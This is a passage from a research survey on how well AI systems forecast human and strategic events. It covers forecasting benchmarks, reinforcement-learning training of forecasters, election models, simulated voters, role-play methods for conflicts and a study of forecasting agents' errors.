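The most serious objection is that forecasters can copy the market price. ForecastBench gives those on its main leaderboard the market's probability from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came close to copying it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

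How well would a forecaster do by copying every time? Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked this out from more than 420,000 market forecasts. (Dominus is a pseudonym.) As of August 11, 2026, the Brier Index on market questions was:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price every time | 70.9 |
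| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which the same models answered the same questions with and without seeing the market price. Nearly all their apparent skill on market questions came from the traders who set that price. The models did little better without the price than someone who always says 50%. Seeing it improved their scores by more than 16 points, but they still did worse than if they had copied it.

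These baseline models can't search the web, so the result doesn't apply directly to agents like Cassi. But 204 of the 273 more elaborate entries on the leaderboard also scored no better than someone who copied the price.

Dominus also ran a stricter test on a larger group of 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. The test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, but ForecastBench had given the forecasters an older and less accurate price. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the information they received.

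Only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) showed much sign of beating the market price on the due date. On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, 17% lower than the market's 0.100. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests run, since with that many tests a few entries will look good by luck.

Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on much the same questions. Cassi's forecasts may well contain information that the market's don't, but its results on new questions would be better evidence.

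In about half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome almost settled. A typical forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. A study of strategic behavior should probably concentrate on those questions, because agreeing that a nearly certain event is nearly certain shows little understanding of the people involved.

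### Contests without a supplied price

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and a team of professional forecasters. Most of the questions seem to be about people's decisions. Murphy sorted 113 questions from the April to June 2025 contest by topic, and 64 were about domestic politics or geopolitics and conflict. The questions didn't come with a market price.

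Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how the best ten bots, working as a team, did against the professionals. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
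| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots fell further behind in the first half of 2025 but had nearly caught up a year later. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Copying a supplied price can't explain this improvement, although a bot could have looked for similar questions on other sites.

In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

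De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the Metaculus scores support his later view.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced another test, FABench, whose 287 questions ask for forecasts as of July 1, 2026. The outcomes are already known, so the researchers can score agents immediately. To keep agents from finding the answers, they let them search only material from before that date. They also blocked prediction-market sites so that agents couldn't look up market prices.

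On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without search, all eight scored below the market. So with search, the leading agents can roughly match a market price, which the ForecastBench baseline models couldn't do without it. Still, 54 questions are too few to show that any model is better than the market, and news articles may have mentioned the odds.

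These results show that AI systems have become much better at forecasting human affairs, but not whether their weather forecasts also improved, because neither Metaculus's overall score nor the Polymarket comparison separates the two kinds of question.

### Weather, finance and geopolitics

FABench scores nine subjects separately. With search, the eight models' average Brier Index was 63.2 on health, 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture. Taken at face value, the weather score means the models would have done slightly better by always forecasting 50%, even though AI weather models produce some of the world's best weather forecasts.

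Language models' scores on weather questions may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a lack of skill. Many FABench questions are about whether a new figure in a scheduled data release will exceed a threshold based on earlier ones. If the threshold is close to the expected figure, the question is nearly a coin toss, and even an excellent forecaster will score about 50. Health questions may have had more obvious answers. Wang and colleagues don't compare each subject with its own base rate, so the scores can't separate skill from difficulty. The smallest subject has only 13 questions. The writers of some questions could also see the outcomes, which may have affected what they asked.

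Comparing the same model with and without search is more informative, because the questions stay the same. Search raised the models' overall scores by an average of 3.4 points. In finance and economics, it added between 2.7 and 4.5 points. In geopolitics, it added little or nothing on average, and it lowered the score of one model, Kimi K3, by 4.8 points.

An earlier study found something similar. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 on questions from prediction markets, with 25 questions in each of six categories. The models answered once from memory and once with up to ten news excerpts. This is how often their yes-or-no answers were right:

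| Model | Finance, no news | Finance, with news | Geopolitics, no news | Geopolitics, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 56% | 84% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 52% | 84% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 68% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 60% | 84% | 84% |

All four models did much better on geopolitics than on finance. If strategic behavior were simply harder to forecast, wars and diplomacy should be among the hardest subjects. However, the high geopolitics scores could come entirely from a tendency to answer no, because many geopolitical questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and it usually doesn't. On Murphy's market questions, which covered many subjects, always answering no would have been correct 88% of the time. We can't rule out this explanation without the share of yes outcomes in each category.

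The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its percentages. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its score could not have been worse than 0.34, which it would have received for giving a probability of 50% whenever it was right and being certain whenever it was wrong. Karkar and Chopra asked for an answer and a confidence level, then treated the confidence as the probability of yes. A model that answered "no" with 85% confidence may therefore have been scored as if it had forecast an 85% chance of yes.

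News improved every model's accuracy on finance but no model's accuracy on geopolitics. Each question is worth four percentage points, so most of these changes amount to one to three questions, and the pattern would be weak evidence on its own. But FABench found much the same pattern with newer models and different questions.

Wang and colleagues' suggested explanation is that search helps most when the decisive evidence is already public. In one of their examples, a central bank's split vote and its guidance were public before the forecast date, and search results about them corrected the models' errors. News about geopolitics, however, is largely commentary and competing predictions, so more searching may turn up what other people expect but not what a government will do.

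## Whether training on one kind of question improves another

A more direct way to test transfer is to train a model on one kind of question and see whether it improves on the other, because a benchmark score doesn't show where a model's skill came from. No published study seems to have trained a language model only on weather or other natural regularities and then tested it on strategic behavior, or the reverse. But several studies have trained models to forecast events, and some tested them on questions unlike those in their training.

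### How a model learns from outcomes

A language model's training text stops at a date called its knowledge cutoff. If researchers ask the model to forecast an event from the following month, they can score the forecast at once because the event has already happened.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with 10,000 questions from Polymarket:

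1. They picked a random date while the question was open and collected news headlines from before that date.
2. The model read the question and the headlines, reasoned in writing, and gave a probability.
3. It received a reward that was higher the smaller its squared error, as in the Brier score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards rather than from model answers, adjusted the model to make well-rewarded reasoning more likely.

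One such algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the model gives a strike a 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% chance in four attempts, and the strike goes ahead. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, averaging 0.155. The update makes the reasoning behind the 70% and 90% forecasts more likely and that behind the 40% forecast less likely. The 90% forecast may just have been reckless, but over thousands of questions, reckless forecasts lose more reward than they gain.

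The standard version of GRPO spoils this by also dividing by how much the rewards vary within the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect. If the right forecast is 80% and all the attempts are close to it, their squared errors vary four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by that variation shrinks the penalty when the event doesn't happen, so training pulls the forecasts toward 94%. As the forecasts rise, the target rises too, until it reaches 100%. Turtel and colleagues saw this happen, with 39% of forecasts below 10% or above 90% when they used the division and 8% when they didn't.

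### What the models practiced on

Later studies used a similar method. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used practice questions that a program generated from news articles. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, an AI forecasting company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to predict whether events would happen by a given date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, mostly used questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister.

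| Study | Practice questions | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 1,265 later ones from Polymarket | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 generated from news | 293 written by people, from Metaculus | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 generated | Metaculus, April to June 2025 | Metaculus score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
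| Chandak and colleagues | 52,000 short-answer and 2,000 yes-or-no | 302 short-answer, from other news outlets | Accuracy and calibration improved |

Every model improved, but the practice and test questions covered much the same mix of news. Still, the model in the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues improved more on the questions written by people than on new generated ones, so its gains didn't come only from learning the quirks of generated questions.

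Part of that improvement may have come from learning that most events people ask about don't happen. Before training, the model scored about the same as it would have by always answering 50%. According to Thinking Machines, 18.8% of comparable questions in an early 2025 Metaculus contest resolved yes. If a similar share of the 293 test questions did, always answering 18.8% would have scored about 0.153, better than the trained model.

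Mantic's model must have learned more than this, because it already did much better than that constant forecast before training. However, its training questions ran to December 2025, months after the test questions, so it could have learned news that revealed some of the answers.

Time-series researchers also test for transfer, but from one set of series to another. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained a forecaster based on a language model using one standard collection of series and tested it on another. It had the lowest error of the methods compared in seven of eight tests. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer from language to time series. It compared a time-series model that started from a small language model's parameters with one that started from random parameters. After 4,096 training steps the two were about equally good, so any early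 advantage from having learned language had disappeared.

### Gains that stayed with the practice questions

Chandak and colleagues also ran a test close to the one needed here. They trained copies of the same model on equal numbers of questions in different formats. On short-answer questions, the model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if right and loses q² if wrong. The untrained model scored −0.009.

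| Practice questions | Score on short-answer questions | Yes-or-no questions from Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 short-answer | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 20,000 yes-or-no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Practice in one format hardly helped with the other, even though both sets of questions were about human affairs. This is some evidence against practice on temperatures helping with strikes. But the two sets differed in more than format. The yes-or-no practice questions came from the prediction market Manifold and went back five years, so many of the outcomes may already have been in the model's training data. Questions it could answer from memory would have given it little practice at forecasting.

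Ye and colleagues applied Chandak and colleagues' training method to a different model, GLM-4.5-Air. The model's errors fell slightly on one set of event questions and rose slightly on another, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the trained model did worse on the second set partly because it searched for less evidence than it had before training.

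A model can also learn a shortcut that works only on its practice questions. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model trained to predict prices on busy prediction markets improved quickly on those questions but did poorly on others. The author suspects that the model learned to find other people's forecasts online, which doesn't work for questions that few people discuss. The versions that did best on new questions had practiced on a wide variety of questions, including some about personal decisions. But the author also changed the search tools during this work, so variety may not be the reason.

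### Calibration or knowledge of people?

Training could improve a model's calibration, its knowledge of how particular people behave, or both. Calibration is much more likely to carry over from weather to strikes. Statisticians separate it from other skill by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall base rate. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

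Suppose half of 100 threatened strikes go ahead. A forecaster gives 50 of them a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, but 70% of the first group and 30% of the second go ahead. Miscalibration is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, resolution is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. If the forecaster learns to say 70% and 30% instead, the score improves to 0.21 even though they know nothing new about unions. To improve it further, they would have to get better at telling which strikes will go ahead.

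The forecaster could have learned this caution from weather forecasts that turned out to be overconfident. It helps with forecasting strikes only if the forecaster is overconfident about those too. Someone who is too sure about rain but too hesitant about strikes would get worse at forecasting strikes by learning to hedge.

Chandak and colleagues have the best evidence that calibration carries over. After training on news events, their model was also better calibrated on three tests that involve no forecasting, which covered short factual questions, graduate-level science and a broad range of academic subjects. On a separate set of long-term questions, the trained model was more consistent overall, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite were further from adding up to 100% than before.

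Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, mostly about politics and finance with some about weather. Training made the model less overconfident, and the typical gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than that of Claude Opus 4.5 but slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Both models had the same search tools and no access to market prices. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues left out those on which the market was more than 90% sure, but the market itself scored 0.189.

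Other results show that training improved more than calibration. When Ye and colleagues gave their model the same articles before and after training, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better (on a scale where the worst score is 2). The articles that the trained version chose improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. The outcome that the model considered most likely also happened more often after training, in 50.5% of cases rather than 41.6%. Making every forecast less extreme couldn't have caused that increase, because it wouldn't have changed which outcome the model considered most likely.

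The trained model had evidently become better at judging which outcome was likely, but it may have done so by learning more about particular governments, reading a question's terms more carefully, or recognizing which kinds of event rarely happen. Only knowledge of governments would be specific to people. None of these studies compares questions about people or organizations that appeared in training with questions about ones that didn't, so their results don't show which of these explains the improvement.

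A trained model can still misjudge people. *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting*, another LessWrong post, describes a small experiment with a trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini. One question was whether Metaculus users would raise their forecast that US manufacturing tax credits would start to require domestic materials. The trained bot found law firms' analyses confirming that a new law included this requirement, and gave a 74% chance that the forecast would rise. An untrained bot gave 15%, and the forecast didn't rise enough. The trained bot had good evidence about the law, but the answer depended on whether other forecasters would notice it in time.

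That bot did better than the untrained one on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no questions. There were only 35 questions, and the two bots used different research procedures, so this is very weak evidence that training helps with forecasting numbers but not human behavior.

### Why good models do well on everything

Another possible test is whether models that score well on ForecastBench's dataset questions also score well on its market questions. Nobody seems to have published that correlation, though it could be calculated from the benchmark's data. A high correlation would be weak evidence of transfer, because a newer and larger model may read better, know more and make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and so do well on both kinds of question even if practice on one doesn't help with the other.

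This explanation fits results from forecasting contests. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that the biggest difference between bots in the first four Metaculus contests was whether they used a frontier model. Ye and colleagues tested five models that had not been trained to forecast, one of them at two effort settings, on two sets of event questions. Across the six results, scores on the two sets had a correlation of about 0.76, and the same model came last on both.

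A researcher could adjust for general ability. Suppose, for example, that dataset and market scores have a correlation of 0.70 with each other, and that their correlations with a test of general ability are 0.80 and 0.85. The correlation that remains among equally able models is:

(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.06

Almost all of the original correlation would then reflect general ability. Even a large remaining correlation wouldn't show that training on one kind of question helps with the other, since developers may have trained the same models on both.

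### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train three identical copies of one model. The first would practice forecasting weather and river levels, and the second would practice forecasting strikes, negotiations and close votes. The third would practice giving probabilities for its answers to factual quiz questions, to show whether calibration training of any kind works as well as forecasting the weather. All three and an untrained copy would then forecast new natural and strategic events that occur after the practice events.

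The weather and strategic questions should have the same format, similar waits until the outcome is known, and the same share of yes outcomes. Otherwise a copy of the model might improve just by learning to answer no, or fail because the format was unfamiliar. During the test, every copy should read the same articles, which should contain no market prices or official weather forecasts that it could repeat as its answer.

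If the weather copy did better on strikes than the untrained copy, the researchers could test whether improved calibration explained the gain. They could fit a simple formula to a separate set of strategic questions and use it to correct the untrained copy's overconfidence, for example by lowering its 90% forecasts to 70%. If the corrected version did at least as well as the weather copy, improved calibration would be enough to explain the gain. If the weather copy still did better, practice on weather had probably also improved how it weighed evidence.

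The researchers would divide the strategic test questions by whether the union or government involved had appeared in the strategic copy's practice questions. If that copy had an advantage only on questions about unions and governments it had already seen, it would have learned about them rather than about bargaining in general.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) used part of this design to predict the behavior of an AI model. It trained a forecaster on two datasets and then briefly on a third. The earlier training improved the forecaster's results whichever dataset came third.

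The test would need many questions. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, which used 1,265 questions, a Brier difference of 0.011 was barely distinguishable from chance, and a gain carried over from weather could easily be smaller. The weather questions would have to cover many dates and regions, because nearby temperatures rise and fall together. Each copy would also need several training runs, since one run might do well by luck.

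## Elections, negotiations and leaders' decisions

Some of the easiest and hardest forecasts about people are political. A national election, like electricity demand, is the sum of millions of choices, and pollsters ask voters about those choices every week. A government's decision to give in to a union may depend on one minister, and nobody polls ministers about such decisions.

### How a poll-based model works

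An election model usually starts with an average of recent polls and allows for past errors in such averages. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points, and in earlier races the difference between the polling average at this stage and the final margin had a standard deviation of 5 points. The lead is 0.6 standard deviations, so the candidate has about a 73% chance of winning.

Most models also use "fundamentals", which are facts about a race other than its polls. *Election forecast* (2026), from the US polling and forecasting website FiftyPlusOne, combines polls with fundraising, past results, information about the candidates and experts' ratings of each race. Decision Desk HQ's *2026 forecast methodology* describes a model that predicts each race from fundamentals using three machine-learning methods, averages the results because the methods tend to make different errors, and then adds the polls.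 If the fundamentals in the example pointed to a 1-point lead and got a quarter of the weight, the expected lead would fall to 2.5 points and the chance of winning to 69%.

Forecasting control of a legislature is harder because polls often miss in the same direction everywhere. Suppose a party needs to win at least one of three seats and has a 20% chance in each. If the three results are independent, its chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If a shared polling error means the party wins either all three or none, its chance is 20%.

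Forecasting an election from polls doesn't require knowing why people vote as they do. Modelers can also test their methods on past elections, much as weather researchers test theirs on past weather. FiftyPlusOne ran its model on every federal election from 2012 to 2024, using only the data available at the time. That covers only seven elections, and although each includes hundreds of races, polling errors are shared across them, so the races are much less informative than hundreds of independent tests.

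### Where strategy enters an election

Turnout is one part of an election that strategy affects. Pollsters have to guess which of the people they interview will vote, and whether someone votes depends partly on whether they expect a close race and where the parties send their canvassers.

Tactical voting means voting for a candidate other than one's favorite because that candidate has a better chance of beating someone the voter dislikes. Suppose 40% of voters prefer party A, 35% prefer B and 25% prefer C, and C's supporters would much rather have B than A. If everyone votes for their favorite, A wins. If more than a fifth of C's supporters switch to B, B wins. But switching makes sense only for voters who expect B to have a better chance than C of beating A, so each of them has to predict how the others will vote. Published polls help them do this, which is one way a poll can change the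 result it is used to predict.

Parties' choices can also break patterns that a model relies on. Candidates often rise in the polls after their party's convention and then fall back, so Nate Silver's 2024 presidential model adjusted for this. But Kamala Harris had replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate only a month before that year's convention, and she didn't rise in the polls afterward. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how the model therefore counted the flat polls in Donald Trump's favor, and calls this a defect. Trump's win doesn't show that the adjustment was right.

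### The 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, the poll-based models and the prediction markets mostly agreed about the House but less so about the Senate. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, gives these final probabilities of Democratic control:

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 79% |
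| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist (model) | 92–93% | About 50% |

Democrats won both chambers. Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, points out that its forecast of who would control Congress beat Kalshi's on each of the last 95 days. But all those comparisons depended on the same two Democratic wins, so any forecaster who gave the Democrats better odds than Kalshi did every day would have beaten it every day, even if those odds were too high.

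Scores on individual races are more informative. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that The New York Times analyzed these scores and found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign. The markets did better near the end, when the polls had become stale.

Human forecasters also did well. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. Alaska was still too close to call. If the Democrat won there, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101; if the Republican won, the scores were 0.108 and 0.130. Lower is better, so the superforecasters were ahead either way. But if the Democrat won Alaska, about two fifths of the gap came from Iowa, where the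 superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%.

None of these comparisons included a language model, and as of early December nobody seems to have published a scored AI forecast of the midterms. The nearest thing is an informal test, *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), in which Wheeler asked ten chatbots two weeks before the election who would win each chamber. When he told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own model first, all ten picked the Democrats to win both. Without that material, six picked the Republicans to keep the Senate.

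The chatbots gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. But the test suggests that their correct answers on the Senate came largely from polls and markets rather than from their own understanding of voters. A poll-based model also depends on polls, but it adds an estimate of how wrong they might be.

### Simulated voters

Language models can also forecast an election by simulating the voters. A researcher gives the model a short description of a person, asks how that person would vote, repeats this for thousands of people, and counts the simulated votes.

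Simulating voters with language models can produce realistic vote totals. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated Czech voters using data from a survey panel and compared the results with the 2021 parliamentary election. OpenAI's GPT-4o models estimated party vote shares with errors in the same range as those of late pre-election polls. But GPT-4o came out years after that election, so it may have learned the result from its training data.

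James Ransom and Richard Whittle avoided that problem by running their simulation on the day of the vote. They simulated the June 2026 by-election in Makerfield, near Manchester, where Andy Burnham was the Labour candidate and Robert Kenyon stood for Reform UK, a right-wing party. They created 42,265 simulated voters from census data on age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. Each voter got a ballot listing 14 candidates and a one-page briefing on the contest, with summaries of national polls and recent local results.

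The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) reports that four of the six models tested predicted a win for Reform's candidate, Kenyon. Burnham won with 54.8% of the vote to Kenyon's 34.5%. The models' estimates of Reform's share ranged from 38.5% to 80.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini came closest, predicting 60.7% for Burnham, but nobody could have known in advance which model to trust.

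Simulating more voters wouldn't have helped. With 42,265 independent votes, random error in a party's share would be about a quarter of a percentage point, while the models differed by 42 points. Each model represented an older man in Makerfield differently and reused its own representation thousands of times.

The models reproduced familiar differences between groups, with older people and men more likely to support Reform. But they mostly missed Burnham's personal appeal, the tactical switch of anti-Reform voters to Labour, and the 6.8% who voted for Restore Britain, a party founded only that February. Tactical voting was hard to capture because each simulated voter answered alone and couldn't find out how the others planned to vote. Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026), a post by the experimenters, suggests letting simulated members of a household talk to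 each other in future.

Other forecasters expected the result. Reskilled reports that Polymarket gave Burnham a 94% chance that afternoon, and Metaculus had given Labour 88.3% the day before. The comparison isn't quite fair to the AI models, because the researchers mostly used small, cheap ones with minimal reasoning. The models were also simulating voters, so their results are little guide to how well they would have forecast the election if asked directly who would win and allowed to search for evidence.

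### Agents that reason about politics

Agents that do search for evidence can misjudge the same strategic features of elections. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes an agent that a political scientist built to trade on Kalshi. The agent gave Labour a 4.1% chance of winning the next UK general election, when the market gave it about 25%. The political scientist suspects that the agent relied on national polls and overlooked the voting system, which elects only the leading candidate in each district and has tended to push voters toward the two main parties.

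Many of the agent's other mistakes had nothing to do with strategy. It estimated a 52.9% chance that Republicans would win both chambers in 2026 because it treated the election as one they had already won. It sometimes gave two rival candidates probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Such errors would spoil a weather forecast just as easily, and newer agents make fewer of them. By August 2026, de Neufville thought forecasting agents understood that probabilities must add up.

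Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* (2026) describes how the same political scientist and a colleague traded on the Texas primaries in March 2026. Their statistical model compared results from the counties that had reported with those counties' demographics and voting history, then estimated the votes still to come elsewhere. It pointed to a narrow lead for John Cornyn in the first round of the Republican Senate race. They bet on a margin of 0 to 3 points when market prices implied about a 20% chance of that outcome, and Cornyn led by about 1.2 points.

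They also had a team of AI agents work on its own. The agents took too long to reach a decision, and some of their arguments made little political sense. One recommended betting on Trump's impeachment because of who might win a Democratic primary in Texas. But the human experts' advantage came from a statistical method rather than a better reading of voters' minds. By election night the strategic choices were over, and the task was to estimate uncounted votes. The evidence also comes from a single night of trading, and Free Systems doesn't give scores for the agents' forecasts.

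### Experts, game theorists and role players

Negotiations have no equivalent of the polling average or the early county results. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, studied which people or methods could predict decisions in real conflicts between a few parties. Participants chose the most likely decision from a list.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three forecasting methods. Some students used unaided judgment, 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts, and other students role-played the conflicts. Each role-player took the part of someone involved and negotiated with the others, and the group's decision became its forecast.

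*Role Play Works*, a later account of the research, reports that the game theorists were right 28% of the time on the five conflicts that involved interaction between parties. Students using unaided judgment were right 27% of the time, and role players 61%. The game theorists had a larger advantage over the students when a sixth conflict was included, but that one didn't involve interaction.

Green then repeated the comparison with three more conflicts. The published version, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), examines whether the game theorists had been at a disadvantage. Green (2004) reports much the same results as before in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*.

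Green and Armstrong (2007), in *The Ombudsman*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight conflicts. The conflicts included a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria and a dispute between football players and management (INFORMS, *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*). Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

| Experiment | Unaided novices | Specialists | Role players |
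|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, five conflicts | 27% | 28% (game theorists) | 61% |
| 2004, eight conflicts | 32% | 31% (game theorists) | 62% |
| 2007, eight conflicts | 29% | 32% (experts) | Not compared |

Experience didn't seem to help either. According to Management Issues' *In a crisis ignore the experts*, experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. The two groups made only 57 and 48 forecasts, so the difference could easily be chance.

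Green and Armstrong argue that parties to a conflict react to each other many times and change as they do so, which is too complicated to work out by thinking. Role players go through these reactions instead of having to work them out. A student playing the employer, for example, makes an offer, hears the union's reply, gets annoyed or worried, and makes another offer. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) examined the easier approach of imagining oneself in the other person's position. They recommended acting out the conflict instead, and groups of novices who did so were correct about 60% of the time across nine conflicts.

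These experiments challenge the idea that forecasting strategic behavior mainly takes knowledge of people or of strategy. The game theorists presumably knew much more about strategy than the students did, but this knowledge hardly improved their forecasts.

Several researchers published criticisms of the 2002 study. J. Scott Armstrong, Green's later co-author, argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that its design favored the game theorists, so even their small advantage over unaided judgment might not be real. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of the commentators' concerns undermined the case for role-playing.

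The small number of conflicts is a more serious weakness. Role players in the 2004 experiment made 105 forecasts, but these covered only eight conflicts. A method that always worked on five of them and never on the other three would also be right about 62% of the time. However, Armstrong reports that role-playing consistently beat game theory across the conflicts in the 2002 study, so one or two cases are less likely to explain the result.

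Disguising a conflict also keeps experts from using much of what they know. A labor lawyer might know how a particular union leader behaved in ten previous disputes, but that doesn't help if the leader's identity is hidden. The experiments therefore show that general expertise adds little to forecasts made from a written description of a conflict, but experts who follow the real parties closely might do better.

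Language models could make role-playing much cheaper, since one model can play both the union and the employer hundreds of times. But Makerfield shows that running the same model thousands of times can just repeat the same mistake. A fair test would also need new conflicts, because a model might recognize the Iraqi and Syrian border dispute even if the details are disguised.

### Where a strong forecasting agent goes wrong

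Studying an AI system's bad forecasts can reveal whether it has particular trouble predicting people. In April 2026, researchers at the AI company FutureSearch published the most detailed study of this kind, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues). They used 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. For each question, they had saved about 10,000 web pages in advance, so agents could search as if it were still October without finding the outcome.

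About 23% of the questions concerned regulation and policy, and another 13% concerned the US government. Others were about the economy, diplomacy and court cases, and a few were about extreme weather.

Four agents answered the questions without any advice on how to forecast. The one based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.131. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.143, 0.151 and 0.165.

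FutureSearch also built an AI system that outperformed the Opus agent, scoring 0.119 to the agent's 0.130 on the 1,367 questions both answered (lower is better). Liptay and colleagues list ways to improve on a single agent, including averaging several runs, giving the agent forecasts on related questions, and looking for biases in its written reasoning.

They then asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, roughly the worst 5% by accuracy and the worst 5% compared with the stronger system. The reviewers thought most of them were good forecasts despite the outcome, which is expected because unlikely events sometimes happen. But they found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24, counting only errors that recurred when the researchers ran the agent again.

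Some of those errors came from the agent's forecasting method. Sometimes it showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then also underrated a milder one. At other times it relied on past frequencies after the process behind them had changed, or made a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one. In the rest, it misread leaders' main incentives or misjudged whether they would do what they had said. Liptay and colleagues call these misjudgments of leaders the dominant failures, although they don't report how many of the 24 errors were of each type.

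They describe two cases in detail:

| Question | Opus agent, two runs | Stronger system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Nigeria's university lecturers start a new national strike? | 72% and 75% | 30% | No |
| Will Brazil's lower house pass a recycling and waste bill? | 30% and 35% | 70% | Yes |

### The Nigerian strike

On October 13, 2025, Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities began a two-week warning strike. The question was whether the union would declare a new nationwide strike, lasting at least seven days, between October 15 and the end of the year. The warning strike didn't count because it had started two days too early. The agent at first thought the answer was already yes, but it noticed the mistake and kept searching.

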